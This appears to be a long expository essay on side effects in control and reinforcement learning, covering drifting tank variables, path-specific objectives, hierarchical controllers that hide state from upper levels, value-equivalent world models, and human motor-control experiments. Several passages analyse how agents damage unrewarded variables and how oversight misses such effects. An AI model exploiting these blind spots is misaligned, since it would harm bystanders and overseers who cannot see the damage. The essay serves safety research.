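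Another remedy is for people to update the score as the world changes. In the worst case this fails, because a robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which gives up omitted attributes only where doing so raises its score. They prove that such a robot improves total value as long as it makes small changes between updates and its score always includes the attributes that currently matter most. Efficiency is a strong assumption for an agent that makes mistakes or works in a noisy environment, since it rules out accidental damage.

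### Two variables under a steady load

A small change to the earlier two-variable example shows how drift can turn into a directed side effect. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of water in two tanks, in litres. The agent has to keep the total at a target, T, by pumping water in or out, and the objective doesn't depend on how the total is divided. As before, random noise with variance 1 disturbs each tank at every step.

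Now suppose that each tank also leaks 0.5 litres per step, and that pumping the same amount takes four times as much effort for the second tank as for the first. The effort is u₁² + 4u₂², where u₁ and u₂ are the amounts pumped. The way to correct the total with the least effort is to make 80% of the correction in the first tank and 20% in the second, because at that split a little more pumping would add the same effort in either tank.

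The leaks lower the total by 1 litre per step, so on average the agent adds 0.8 litres to the first tank and 0.2 to the second. The first tank gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 litres and the second loses 0.3. The difference between them therefore grows by 0.6 litres per step and reaches 60 after 100 steps.

Noise also spreads the difference. If n₁ and n₂ are the random disturbances in one step, the agent's response to them changes the difference by −0.6(n₁ + n₂). Together with the disturbances themselves, the difference changes by

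n₁ − n₂ − 0.6(n₁ + n₂) = 0.4n₁ − 1.6n₂,

which has a variance of 0.16 + 2.56 = 2.72. After 100 steps the variance is 272, and the typical spread is about 16 litres.

| Conditions | Average difference after 100 steps | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pumping costs, no leaks | 0 | 14 |
| Equal pumping costs, leaks | 0 | 14 |
| Unequal pumping costs, no leaks | 0 | 16 |
| Unequal pumping costs, leaks | 60 | 16 |

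The average difference between the tanks moves only when the agent has steady work to do and one way of doing it is cheaper. Swapping the two pumping costs would make it move just as fast in the other direction. If the tanks had to stay within 10 litres of each other, about 48% of runs would fail at step 100 in the original version, compared with about 99.9% with leaks and unequal costs. The agent controls the total equally well in every version.

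A short test could miss the problem because the average shift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number. After four steps the average shift is 2.4 litres and the spread is 3.3 litres, so a single run would reveal little. The shift exceeds the spread after about eight steps.

The agent gains nothing from the imbalance itself. Moving 10 litres from one tank to the other would not change the cost-to-go, which depends only on the total. The imbalance is a by-product of correcting the total with the least effort. It is still a directed side effect, because correcting both tanks equally would keep the average difference at zero but take 56% more effort. When a variable has no effect on the cost-to-go, the only guarantee is that nothing corrects it, and its average can still move if the agent's lowest-effort actions happen to move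 it.

### Removing the incentive

In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) draws a similar distinction between instrumental control incentives and impact incentives. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can do better at its objective by influencing that variable. Impact incentives also cover influence that is only a side effect. The agent in the server example has an instrumental control incentive over the database, whereas the imbalance between the tanks is a side effect.

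*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove an agent's instrumental control incentives over "delicate" parts of the environment, which are both hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. In the paper's graphs, arrows run from causes to effects, and an agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action through that variable to its reward.

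The method trains the agent to maximise only the effects that don't pass through the delicate variable. The designer calculates the reward for each action with the delicate variable set to the value it would have had under some default action. The designer can estimate that value by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or holding the variable at its present value. Influencing the delicate variable no longer raises the calculated reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence it.

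In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long path and collects 1.

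Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, and afterwards it took the short path, since the way was clear. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. But the objective only removes the incentive to cause such a change, so the agent has no reason to undo one that happens by accident.

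The tanks show this limit more starkly. Suppose the designer declares the difference between them delicate. The difference has no effect on the agent's cost, so there is no path through it to remove. The path-specific objective is therefore the same as the original, the agent pumps exactly as before, and the average difference still reaches 60 litres. Farquhar and colleagues note when presenting their main proof that the agent may still systematically affect the delicate variable as a side effect.

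Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulated recommendation system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them, and those who clicked on its recommendations came back more often. Training periodically copied the most successful recommenders, which rewarded recommenders for making users more predictable. Treating users' preferences as delicate reduced the change in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, for all three ways of estimating the default value.

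None of them stopped preferences from changing, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed preferences somewhat, because showing users a topic was enough to increase their interest in it. Accurate recommenders changed preferences faster because they showed users the same topics more often. A shift in the average therefore doesn't prove that an agent has an incentive to cause it. Measuring the incentive's effect requires comparing the agent with one that lacks the incentive, as this experiment did.

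Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function's implementation, which designers can isolate, or for political preferences, which already withstand many competing influences. They note that one counterexample can disprove stability, while proving it seems hard and is a matter of degree.

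A pipe between the tanks limits the difference between them, and a wider pipe limits it more. If the pipe evens out 10% of the difference at each step, the average difference levels off at 6 litres instead of growing indefinitely, with a typical spread of 3.8 litres. About one run in seven is still outside the 10-litre limit at any given time. If a wider pipe evens out half of the difference at each step, the average stays at 1.2 litres and almost no run exceeds the limit.

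## Theory: what the upper level of a hierarchy does not see

A single controller can at least measure a variable that its objective leaves out. The agent on the shared server could list the files in the photo archive, even though its objective gave it no reason to. In a hierarchical agent, the upper level sets goals from a summary, which may also leave out the archive. In that case, the upper level couldn't protect the archive even if someone added it to the objective.

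### The two-level controller

In the scheme for robot arms introduced earlier, Todorov and colleagues have the designer choose a function h that turns the full state, x, into the summary state, y = h(x). The upper level's command, v, specifies how y should change, and the lower level uses x and v to compute the controls, u, such as the torque of each motor. (Here v is a command, and g(x) below is a function that the designer picks. They are not the cost-to-go and its slope, which had the same letters earlier.)

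The summary h(x) must contain enough information to compute q(x), the part of the task cost that depends on the state, so there must be some function q̃ for which q̃(h(x)) = q(x). Todorov and colleagues also recommend using the smallest summary that still allows satisfactory control. Both rules depend only on the agent's own cost. A variable people care about can be left out of the summary without breaking either rule, and the preference for small summaries is a reason to leave it out.

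As before, the state changes at the rate a(x) + B(x)u, where a is the passive motion and B describes the effect of the controls. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the full state into the resulting change in the summary. The designer also specifies how the summary should behave from the upper level's point of view: it should change at the rate f(y) + G(y)v, where f is its motion without any command and G is the effect of the command. The actual and specified rates agree if

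JBu = f + Gv − Ja.

The right-hand side, c for short, is the change that the controls have to supply after allowing for passive motion. With more controls than summary variables, many choices of u satisfy the equation. The lower level picks the one that minimises the effort, ½uᵀRu. If the controls have no upper or lower limits and can move every part of the summary, the solution is

u = R⁻¹Xᵀ(XR⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹c, where X = JB.

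The two leaking tanks from the previous section fit this scheme if the summary is the total amount of water. X is then (1, 1), R has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, and the formula gives the same 80:20 split of the pumping as before. The difference between the tanks therefore still grows to an average of 60 litres after 100 steps, but now the upper level cannot detect it.

The upper level also can't calculate exactly how much effort its commands will take, because the effort depends on every individual control. Todorov and colleagues say this is why their scheme only approximates the optimal controller.

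### A free choice in the null space

The null space consists of the directions in which the full state can change while the summary stays the same. For the tanks, it is the movement of water from one to the other. Minimising effort settles what happens there by default, but the designer can add another preference. Todorov and colleagues do this with a function g(x), which assigns a penalty to each state. The lower level then minimises effort plus a term that favours moving towards states with a lower penalty. The solution gains an extra part,

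−N(NᵀRN)⁻¹NᵀBᵀ∇g,

where ∇g is the slope of the penalty and the columns of N are the changes in the controls that leave the summary alone. Since the whole expression starts with N, it can't interfere with the upper level's command.

Suppose the designer of the tanks chooses g = (x₁ − x₂)²/16, and the first tank holds 10 litres more than the second. The extra part takes 0.5 litres from the first tank and adds 0.5 litres to the second, so the difference shrinks by 1 litre and the total stays the same. The lower level now makes up for the leaks by pumping 0.3 and 0.7 litres instead of 0.8 and 0.2. By the earlier measure, u₁² + 4u₂², its effort rises from 0.8 to 2.05.

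Todorov and colleagues leave the choice of g to the user and don't use it in their own simulations. Liu and Todorov use it in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of a 7-DOF Arm Model* to keep the joints of a simulated arm away from their limits. In one reach, the penalty moved the first joint away from its limit, and the third joint had to move further to keep the hand in the same place. So g protects only what the designer writes into it, and it can shift movement to another part of the null space. In principle, it could protect things that people care about, if someone can identify and measure them.

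### Counting the unseen directions

Liu and Todorov's arm model has seven joint angles. If the upper level commands only the fingertip's position, which takes three numbers, the joints can still move in 7 − 3 = 4 independent directions without moving the fingertip. One swings the elbow, and the other three turn the hand around the fingertip. If the hand is holding a full cup, some of those turns would spill it.

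More of the state is hidden from the upper level in the complete model, which has 28 state variables: seven joint angles, seven joint velocities and 14 muscle activations. The upper level receives only the position and velocity of the fingertip, and it commands a force on the fingertip.

| | Lower level | Upper level | Directions unseen or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 7 joint angles | 3 coordinates | 4 |
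| Full state | 28 numbers | 6 numbers | 22 |
| Commands | 14 muscle controls | 3 components of force | 11 |

Some of the hidden detail can matter to the task. Two postures with the fingertip in the same place may respond differently to gravity, so the same command can have different results. When Liu and Todorov's upper level treated the arm as a simple mass at the fingertip, it planned a straight path that the arm couldn't follow, and the fingertip missed the target by a wide margin. After they gave the upper level continuous information about how the arm's passive motion was affecting the fingertip, it planned a curved path that the arm followed accurately.

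Poor performance alerts a designer when the summary omits something task-relevant, but there is no such warning when it omits something only bystanders care about, because performance stays good. Todorov and colleagues call the choice of summary an open question and describe two extremes. A summary consisting only of a performance score would reduce every command to "perform better", without specifying how. A summary containing the full state would remove the advantage of having two levels.

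Further levels can't reduce the loss and may add to it. Li and colleagues suggested making the lower level itself hierarchical, with a general model of the body at the bottom and models for specific tasks above it. Suppose a third level receives its own summary, z = k(y). Any change that leaves y the same also leaves z the same, and k may hide other changes too. If z is only the distance from the fingertip to the target, the third level can't detect movements around the target at a constant distance. This adds two directions to the four already hidden, so six of the seven directions of joint movement are hidden from the third level. Better reasoning can't recover them from z, so the third level would need a separate source of information.

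### Hierarchy without a designer

Building the agent as a single controller doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Todorov and colleagues report that optimal controllers for redundant tasks look hierarchical even when nobody designs them that way. In the earlier example of two variables with a fixed sum, the controller behaved as if an upper level had received only the sum.

They examined this more closely in a simulated "arm" made of two points on a line, a hand and an elbow, with three muscle-like actuators. The hand had to follow a moving target. The optimal controller was a table of numbers that converted nine state variables into three commands, so it could have responded to up to three independent combinations of those variables. A standard decomposition gave the strengths of these responses as 447.6, 1.9 and 0. The controller's behaviour therefore depended almost entirely on one combination,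 which closely matched the distance between hand and target. Todorov and colleagues had used that distance as the summary in a two-level controller for the same arm.

When the commands were noisy, the hand followed the target reliably under both controllers, but the elbow wandered. The stiffness and damping of the actuators limited how far it wandered. Todorov and colleagues write that nobody can blame the controller for "failing to accomplish something we did not ask for". They advise anyone who wants the elbow to follow a certain path to include that in the performance criterion. This is reasonable advice for an arm, but it doesn't help people who can't list in advance everything they want.

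The single controller has one advantage for oversight, which is that a person could read the elbow's position from its inputs. The upper level of the two-level controller never receives that position, but the designer of a two-level controller knows what the summary contains. Todorov and colleagues note that in complex tasks the summary an optimal controller implicitly uses may be hard to guess, because it depends on the cost-to-go rather than directly on the task cost.

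### Designs that discard detail on purpose

Several methods in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, leave out detail by design. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton built a hierarchy of managers to find a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on. A manager sets tasks for the level below, such as moving to the region to the south or searching the current one.

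Under their principle of information hiding, a manager receives the agent's location only at the scale of its own choices. In an eight-by-eight maze, one level distinguishes all 64 squares, the next 16 blocks, and the next four quarters. After setting a task, a manager regains control only when the agent's location changes at the manager's own scale. It also needs information about whether the task succeeded and what it cost. The manager has no occasion to react to a side effect that leaves the location at that scale, the task's success and its cost unchanged.

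Dayan and Hinton also hide rewards. A sub-manager earns its reward by completing its assigned task, even if the task is useless for the manager's own goal, and earns nothing for advancing that goal in some other way. This lets the lower levels learn useful skills before the agent has found the main goal, but it also means that a sub-manager earns nothing for protecting a variable its task doesn't mention, even if the top-level objective includes that variable.

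In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system learned more slowly than an ordinary learner at first but much faster later. Dayan and Hinton warn that hiding detail can make a problem insoluble if what happens next depends on that detail. The approach is still in use. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a neural-network version in which a manager chooses the direction in which a worker should change the agent's state, but not how the worker should do it.

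Another method groups states that are equivalent for the task. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. On the shared server, two states that differ only in whether the photo archive exists are bisimilar because the archive never affects the program's speed, but states with and without the required library are not. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trains a neural network to represent states this way, with the stated aim of discarding anything irrelevant to control.

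The alternative is to train the network to reconstruct what the agent observes. According to *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021), such a representation transfers more easily to other tasks but can store unnecessary or distracting details. Someone worried about side effects may want to keep those details. Learned groupings can also fail at their intended purpose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual measure of similarity can't represent certain distinct situations.

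### World models that can be wrong about irrelevant things

Some agents plan with a learned model that predicts the results of their actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such a model only needs to be accurate about what planning uses. They start with a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a set of functions that give each state a score. A model is value equivalent to the real world if, for every policy and function in the sets, it correctly predicts the immediate reward plus the discounted average score of the next state.

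The more policies and functions there are, the fewer models qualify. In a world with 10 states and four actions, the table of transition probabilities has 400 entries. By their bound, a model that is correct for four independent policies and five independent functions could still have up to 200 degrees of freedom. With ten functions, only the true table would qualify. Including a function that equals 1 while the photo archive exists and 0 otherwise would make the model predict the archive's survival correctly, but someone would have to think of including it.

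The later *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the model give the agent's correct long-run reward for each policy. The paper proves that if a model does this for all policies, the best plan in the model is also the best plan in the real world. It also shows that the model can assign arbitrary behaviour to variables that don't affect the reward. The model could predict that the archive will survive an action that actually deletes it, and still produce plans that earn the agent the most reward.

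This is a more serious problem for oversight than a missing variable. A person who consulted the model about side effects could get a definite but wrong answer, and the agent's good performance would be no evidence that the answer was right. The model isn't necessarily wrong, but the training objective doesn't correct it if it is. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), reached superhuman performance at all three board games with a model of this general kind. The model's internal state doesn't have to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct what the system observed.

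### Hierarchies in animals and people

Animals also divide control between levels. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019) identifies six design principles that recur in artificial controllers and help explain nervous systems. Three are about efficiency and skill: storing solutions to frequently repeated movements, coordinating several joints, and planning over periods longer than a single motor command. The other three are about how the levels divide their work. Different parts receive different information, lower levels can act partly on their own, and each part may learn from its own objective.

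These divisions have benefits worth keeping. A part with fewer inputs can learn from less experience, and a walking controller that receives no information about the current task can be reused for the next one. Lower levels that work independently also make the system more robust. Merel and colleagues cite an early description of cats whose cerebral cortex had been removed. The cats could still walk, but in the first days after the operation, a cat that walked into a corner kept pushing its head against the wall and escaped only by accident. Its lower levels could produce the movement without detecting that it no longer served any purpose.

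Merel and colleagues suggest that one role of the higher levels is to detect unexpected events and adjust the behaviour. The higher levels can do this only for events that their inputs reveal. If they also issue commands less often than the lower levels act, a hidden change has more time to build up before the next decision.

Keeping one level steady may also conflict with keeping another steady. *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production* (De, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 people who pressed on sensors with two fingers of each hand. The upper level was the total force, shared between the hands, and the lower level was each hand's force, shared between its fingers. A screen displayed the total, the two hand forces or all three. For each force, the researchers checked whether variations in its parts tended to cancel out, which would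 mean the parts were compensating for one another.

When people saw only the total, their hands compensated for each other, so the force of each hand varied. Across participants, the variation that cancelled out in the total correlated with the variation in each hand's force at above 0.9 in every condition. Much of this is arithmetic, because if the total is steady, one hand's force must fall when the other's rises. In the earlier example of two variables with a fixed sum, the variance of the sum was 2 after 100 steps, but the variance of each variable was about 50.

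The effect of the display is more informative. When people saw only the hand forces, their hands didn't compensate for each other to steady the total, even though the targets for each hand indirectly limited it. When they saw all three forces continuously, they stabilised the hand forces but again not the total. They did stabilise all three when the display hid each force while it was on target. The lack of compensation also didn't make the total inaccurate. Displaying the hand forces greatly reduced the overall variation, and De and colleagues stress that stability in their sense is different from accuracy. The experiment supports the idea that the information a controller receives affects what it corrects, but it doesn't show that protecting lower-level variables has to make the overall result worse.

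### Whether the parts are agents

In the arm controllers, the lower level is a mechanism with no goals of its own, whereas companies and states consist of people and departments that have goals. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an interview conducted by Anthropic's language model Claude, Jan Kulveit argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. He thinks the subject resembles the study of conflict and cooperation before game theory, with plenty of informal knowledge scattered across fields.

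Kulveit wants the theory to describe the whole and its parts as the same type of object, so that a company and its employees are both agents. It should represent their goals or beliefs and describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. He hopes it could eventually express what it means for the whole to be kind to its parts. Todorov and colleagues' scheme doesn't meet these criteria, because only its upper level pursues a task. Dayan and Hinton's scheme comes closer, since every manager learns from its own rewards, but it gives managers absolute power over their sub-managers, which leaves little room for conflict between levels.

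Kulveit thinks a human mind can reasonably be modelled as a composite, and expects that the first artificial general intelligence could be too. A commenter on his post sees little use in describing a mind as several agents, and expects early general AI systems to have separate components whose different abilities and tendencies don't amount to agency. Another commenter warns against a theory that applies the same rules at every scale, because in physics the behaviour of a large system can differ fundamentally from that of its parts.

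The upper level loses information whether or not the lower level is an agent. The lower level of Liu and Todorov's arm is clearly not one, and it still hides 22 dimensions from the level above. Agency would affect what happens in those dimensions. A mechanism that minimises effort changes hidden variables only as a by-product, while a component with its own task, such as a language-model sub-agent, might have a reason to change them.

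The first commenter also asks if the key question is still whether the agents at the top are aligned. Kulveit replies that the top level in his sense needn't be the most powerful one. His example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which is made up of its members but has little agency of its own. The tank example suggests a further answer, which is that an upper level could want exactly what the owner wants, including equal amounts of water in both tanks, and still let the difference grow to 60 litres because it receives only the total.

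## Experiments on human movement

If the minimal intervention principle describes the human nervous system, people's movements should vary more in task-irrelevant dimensions than in task-relevant ones. Deviations in the irrelevant dimensions should also last longer, and people should not resist a push that doesn't interfere with the task. Researchers have tested each prediction with a different kind of experiment. The results support the first two predictions well, but people often resist pushes they could safely ignore, and the variables they allow to drift usually stay within a limited range.

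In these experiments, a dimension is task-irrelevant if it doesn't affect the goal the experimenter set. None of the experiments includes anything like the glass beside the arm, which matters only to someone else.

### How much each direction varies

The uncontrolled manifold is the set of body states that give the same task result. In 1999, the movement scientists John Scholz and Gregor Schöner turned this idea into a test of what the nervous system controls.

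The researcher chooses the variables to measure, such as the seven joint angles of the arm, and a result that the nervous system might be controlling, such as the position of the fingertip. A participant then repeats the movement many times. The researcher calculates which small changes in the joint angles, relative to the average posture, would leave the fingertip where it is. These changes make up the null space of the task, in the sense used in the previous section. The researcher then splits each repetition's difference from the average posture into a part in the null space and a part that moves the fingertip.

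The last step is to divide the variance of each part by its number of dimensions and compare the results. For the arm, four dimensions leave the fingertip in place and three move it. If the total variance were 20 in the four harmless dimensions and 6 in the other three, the variance per dimension would be 5 and 2. This would suggest that the nervous system stabilises the fingertip. Without the division, the harmless part could look more variable just because it has more dimensions.

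Gaze is an easier example because its direction is the sum of only two angles, that of the eyes in the head and that of the head on the body. If the head turns 6 degrees too far and the eyes turn 5 degrees too little, the gaze is off by only 1 degree, while the difference between the two angles is off by 11. *Random walk of motor planning in task-irrelevant dimensions* (van Beers, Brenner and Smeets, 2013) analysed recordings of people who shifted their gaze by 80 or 100 degrees. In the recordings shown from one typical participant, the errors of the head and eyes were nearly equal and opposite, and the direction of gaze varied much less than either angle.

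Todorov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an object held in the hand. Six people held a 25-centimetre wooden pointer and moved it repeatedly between three targets on their own bodies, one on each leg and one on the left upper arm. They always touched the targets with the same tip. A sensor tracked the pointer's position and orientation, so the researchers could calculate where both tips were. The tip that touched the targets varied less than the unused one. Both tips varied less near a target than halfway through the movement, but the difference was much larger for the tip in use.

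Todorov and colleagues take this as evidence that the nervous system doesn't plan a path for every joint and then follow it.

Variance alone can't fully support a conclusion about control, however, because Berret and Jean's simulated arm produced the same pattern without feedback. People's endpoints also scatter mostly along a target line when they can't see their hand, but they can still feel where their arm is. Berret and Jean suggest testing patients who have lost this feeling, and letting them see the arm only before they move. If their endpoints still scattered mostly along the line, feedback during the movement could not be the reason.

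Control can also change while the variance stays the same. Togo, Yoshioka and Imamizu (2017), in *Control strategy of hand movement depends on target redundancy*, asked ten men to reach for a wide bar, where the sideways position of the hand didn't matter, and then for a smaller target, where it did. They made the smaller target just wide enough to fit each man's usual sideways scatter on the bar, so the scatter was about the same in both tasks. At the end of each reach, a robotic handle moved the hand by 7 millimetres and measured how strongly the arm resisted.

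The arm resisted sideways movement less when the target was the bar. Resistance in the other direction, which mattered in both tasks, didn't change significantly. Part of the difference appeared within about 28 milliseconds, too soon for a deliberate response, so Togo and colleagues think the nervous system had set that part in advance. Tagliabue and colleagues had earlier found no such change in stiffness, though Togo and colleagues cite several studies that agree with theirs.

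### How long deviations last

The order of the movements provides better evidence, because a correction appears as a change from one movement to the next. In the main experiment by van Beers and colleagues, six people reached with a stylus for a line 6 centimetres long. They couldn't see their hand while it moved, but afterwards they saw where it had stopped and received a score based on its distance from the line. Each person made 200 reaches to each of three targets. One of these, the Forward target, pointed in the direction of the reach, so stopping a little early or late didn't affect the score.

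The researchers calculated the correlation between each endpoint and the next. A correlation of 0 means that the position of one endpoint doesn't help predict the next, and a correlation close to 1 means each endpoint tends to fall near the previous one. For the Forward target, the average correlation was 0.54 along the line and 0.03 across it. The hand's position along the line drifted slowly, while errors across the line didn't carry over to the next movement.

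If people aimed at the same point every time and noise shifted each reach independently, both correlations would be about zero. van Beers and colleagues therefore propose a random walk, in which each aim starts from the last one:

aim = previous aim + planning noise

endpoint = aim + execution noise.

Planning noise arises when the brain prepares the command, and it carries over to later reaches. Execution noise arises in the nerves and muscles that execute the command, and it affects only the current reach. In the direction across the line, the model also subtracts a fraction of the previous error from the aim.

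The researchers assumed, based on earlier work, that planning noise makes up 21% of the variance of a single reach. Under that assumption, the most accurate policy is to correct about 40% of each error. Correcting the whole error would be less accurate, because most of it comes from execution noise that will not recur. With a 40% correction, successive errors are uncorrelated, which is close to what the researchers measured for errors across the line.

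Along the line, the model makes no correction, so planning noise accumulates. After 200 reaches, the typical spread of the aim would be √(200 × 0.21), or about 6.5 times the scatter of a single reach. The aim drifts in the same way as the difference between the two variables in the earlier fixed-sum example. Van Beers and colleagues stress that planning noise accumulates in both directions and that only the amount of correction differs. They suggest that this noise comes from random changes in the connections between neurons, though the nervous system may also vary its commands to find better ones.

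In simulations of 200 reaches, the random walk produced a correlation of about 0.80 along the line, well above the 0.54 that the researchers measured. The likely reason is that some participants drifted towards an end of the line and then had to correct their aim to avoid missing the target. The number of reaches that stopped within a centimetre of an end ranged from 2 to 142 across participants, and those with more of these reaches had lower correlations (r = −0.83). With six participants, this is only suggestive, but it makes sense because position along the line becomes task-relevant near the ends.

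The participants might also have produced the correlation by trying one spot on the line for a while and then switching to another. The researchers estimated when each person could have switched and simulated the result. For the Forward target, the simulated correlation was too low for every participant, so switching can't be the full explanation. For a second target, a line at 45 degrees to the first, the simulated correlation matched the measured one on average, so the data for that target don't rule out switching.

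Other movements show a weaker version of the same contrast. In the gaze recordings, the correlation between successive movements was close to zero for gaze direction but 0.23 for the difference between the head and eye angles. When people made repeated eye or arm movements to a small target, the correlation was near zero for the distance they moved and about 0.14 for their top speed.

Walking provides a longer series of movements. Dingwell, John and Cusumano (2010), in *Do Humans Optimally Exploit Redundancy to Control Step Variability in Walking?*, recorded 17 healthy young adults on a treadmill at five speeds, averaging 272 strides per trial. A person on a treadmill only has to stay on the belt, and many sequences of strides achieve that. The researchers hypothesized that people would nevertheless try to match the belt's speed on every stride. A stride's speed is its length divided by its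 duration, so a longer stride can still match the belt's speed if it takes proportionally longer.

The walkers' strides varied much more in ways that preserved speed than in ways that changed it. If a stride was both longer and slower to complete than usual, the next few strides tended to be like it. But the walkers slightly over-corrected deviations in speed, so a stride that was too fast tended to be followed by one that was too slow. An optimal controller in the researchers' model produced no such reversals, and the researchers had to make its corrections 24% stronger to match the walkers.

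The researchers also shuffled the order of the recorded strides, keeping each stride's length paired with its time. The shuffled strides still varied mainly in ways that preserved speed, even though each one was now unrelated to the one before. Someone who measured only the variance would have wrongly inferred selective control in a sequence that had no control from stride to stride.

When the researchers shuffled stride lengths and times separately, the preference for constant speed disappeared. The researchers could still produce shuffled sequences that would have kept a walker on the belt, so matching the belt's speed on every stride was the walkers' own strategy rather than a requirement of the task. Dingwell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people walking to a metronome closely controlled the timing of their strides, but not their length or speed. People walking freely on the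 ground controlled none of the three closely. An observer who knew only a task's formal requirements could therefore be wrong about which variables a person would correct.

### How people respond to a push

Disturbing people's movements shows more directly what they correct. In *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*, ten people held a robotic handle in each hand and reached 10 centimetres with both hands. They either moved two cursors to two targets or moved one cursor, placed at the average position of their hands, to a single target. On half of the reaches, one of the handles pushed the person's hand sideways.

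With two cursors, only the hand that the robot had pushed corrected its movement. With one shared cursor, both hands corrected the error, and the hand that the robot hadn't pushed began correcting within 190 milliseconds of the start of the movement. The pushed hand corrected less of the error than it did with two cursors, by about as much as the optimal controller predicted.

The experimenters hid the cursor during some of the reaches to test whether participants were simply reacting to the sight of the shared cursor going off course. The two conditions then differed only in what people thought they were controlling, and both hands still corrected the error in the one-cursor condition. In a further experiment, eight people made 80 reaches against a steady push on one hand. With two cursors, only that hand adapted to the push, but with one cursor both hands did.

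These results are strong evidence that feedback depends on the task, because the push and the movements were physically similar in both conditions. They are weaker evidence that people leave harmless errors alone, because a push on one hand always moves the shared cursor and so is never harmless in the one-cursor task. A direct test would push the two hands equally far in opposite directions, leaving the cursor where it was.

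The reaches without a push provide some indirect evidence. The correlation between the two hands' sideways errors was −0.81 with one visible cursor and −0.22 with two. With one cursor, when one hand went too far left, the other usually went too far right, and neither returned to its own usual path.

### Corrections that the task doesn't need

*Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, 2013) presents its results as counterexamples to the minimal intervention principle. Twelve people held a light object still between the thumb, index finger and middle finger for 68 seconds at a time, while sensors measured each finger's force.

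The three forces can change together in three ways. All of them can rise or fall, which tightens or loosens the grip on the object. The index finger can push harder while the middle finger pushes less, or the reverse. Neither of these changes moves the object. If the thumb pushes harder while the two fingers push less, the object accelerates, so this third kind of change is task-relevant.

The sizes of the variations were as the principle predicts. When participants had no display of their force, the total squeeze accounted for about 90% of the variance, trading between the fingers for 5–10%, and the change that would move the object for only 1–3%. (The paper's abstract attributes more than 98% to the total squeeze, a figure that fits the detailed results only if it also includes trading between the fingers.)

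Rácz and Valero-Cuevas then measured how quickly each deviation grew over time. They summarised the growth as an exponent. An exponent of 0.5 means that the force wanders like a random walk, which they take as a sign that nothing corrects it. A lower exponent means that later changes tend to reverse earlier ones, and a higher exponent means that changes tend to continue in the same direction. The averages were roughly as follows:

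| Change in force | Affects the task? | 1–50 milliseconds | 250–500 milliseconds | 3.5–7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total squeeze | No | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Trading between fingers | No | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Push that moves the object | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Over a few seconds, participants corrected all three changes, the task-relevant one most strongly, but they also limited changes that did not affect the object. Over less than 50 milliseconds, they corrected none of the three.

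The lack of correction at the shortest times is not much of a problem for the principle, because signals need time to travel between the hand and the brain, and Rácz and Valero-Cuevas accept that the nervous system may be too slow. The corrections over longer periods were probably not attempts to avoid dropping the object, because participants squeezed much harder than they needed to and the pattern was the same in both halves of each trial. But Todorov and Jordan define a deviation as redundant only if it leaves the total future cost unchanged, and that cost includes effort. Squeezing harder takes more effort, so it could be worth correcting even if it makes no difference to the object.

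If a researcher can defend the principle by adding an unmeasured cost to explain any unexpected correction, the principle becomes very hard to refute. The experiment still counts against a simpler version, in which people control only what affects the experimenter's goal.

Effort can't so easily explain the results of *Implicit motor adaptation patterns in a redundant motor task manipulating a stick* (Kobayashi and Nozaki, 2024). Participants held two handles and moved the tip of a virtual stick to a target on a screen. In one experiment with 20 people, the display gradually tilted the stick around its tip as the tip moved, by up to 6 degrees. The tilt had no effect on the task, because the tip still went exactly where the person's hands sent it. It also required no extra effort, because only the picture had changed. Participants didn't notice the tilt, and the minimal intervention principle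 predicts that they would carry on as before.

Instead, they partly corrected it by tilting the stick the other way, which made their performance slightly worse. People normally tilt the stick a little when they reach to one side, probably because this shortens the distance their hands have to travel. When participants changed the tilt, they also changed the direction of the tip, as if the two movements were linked, and the tip went slightly off target. Kobayashi and Nozaki think the nervous system predicts how the whole stick should look and tries to reduce any mismatch, even one that doesn't affect the goal.

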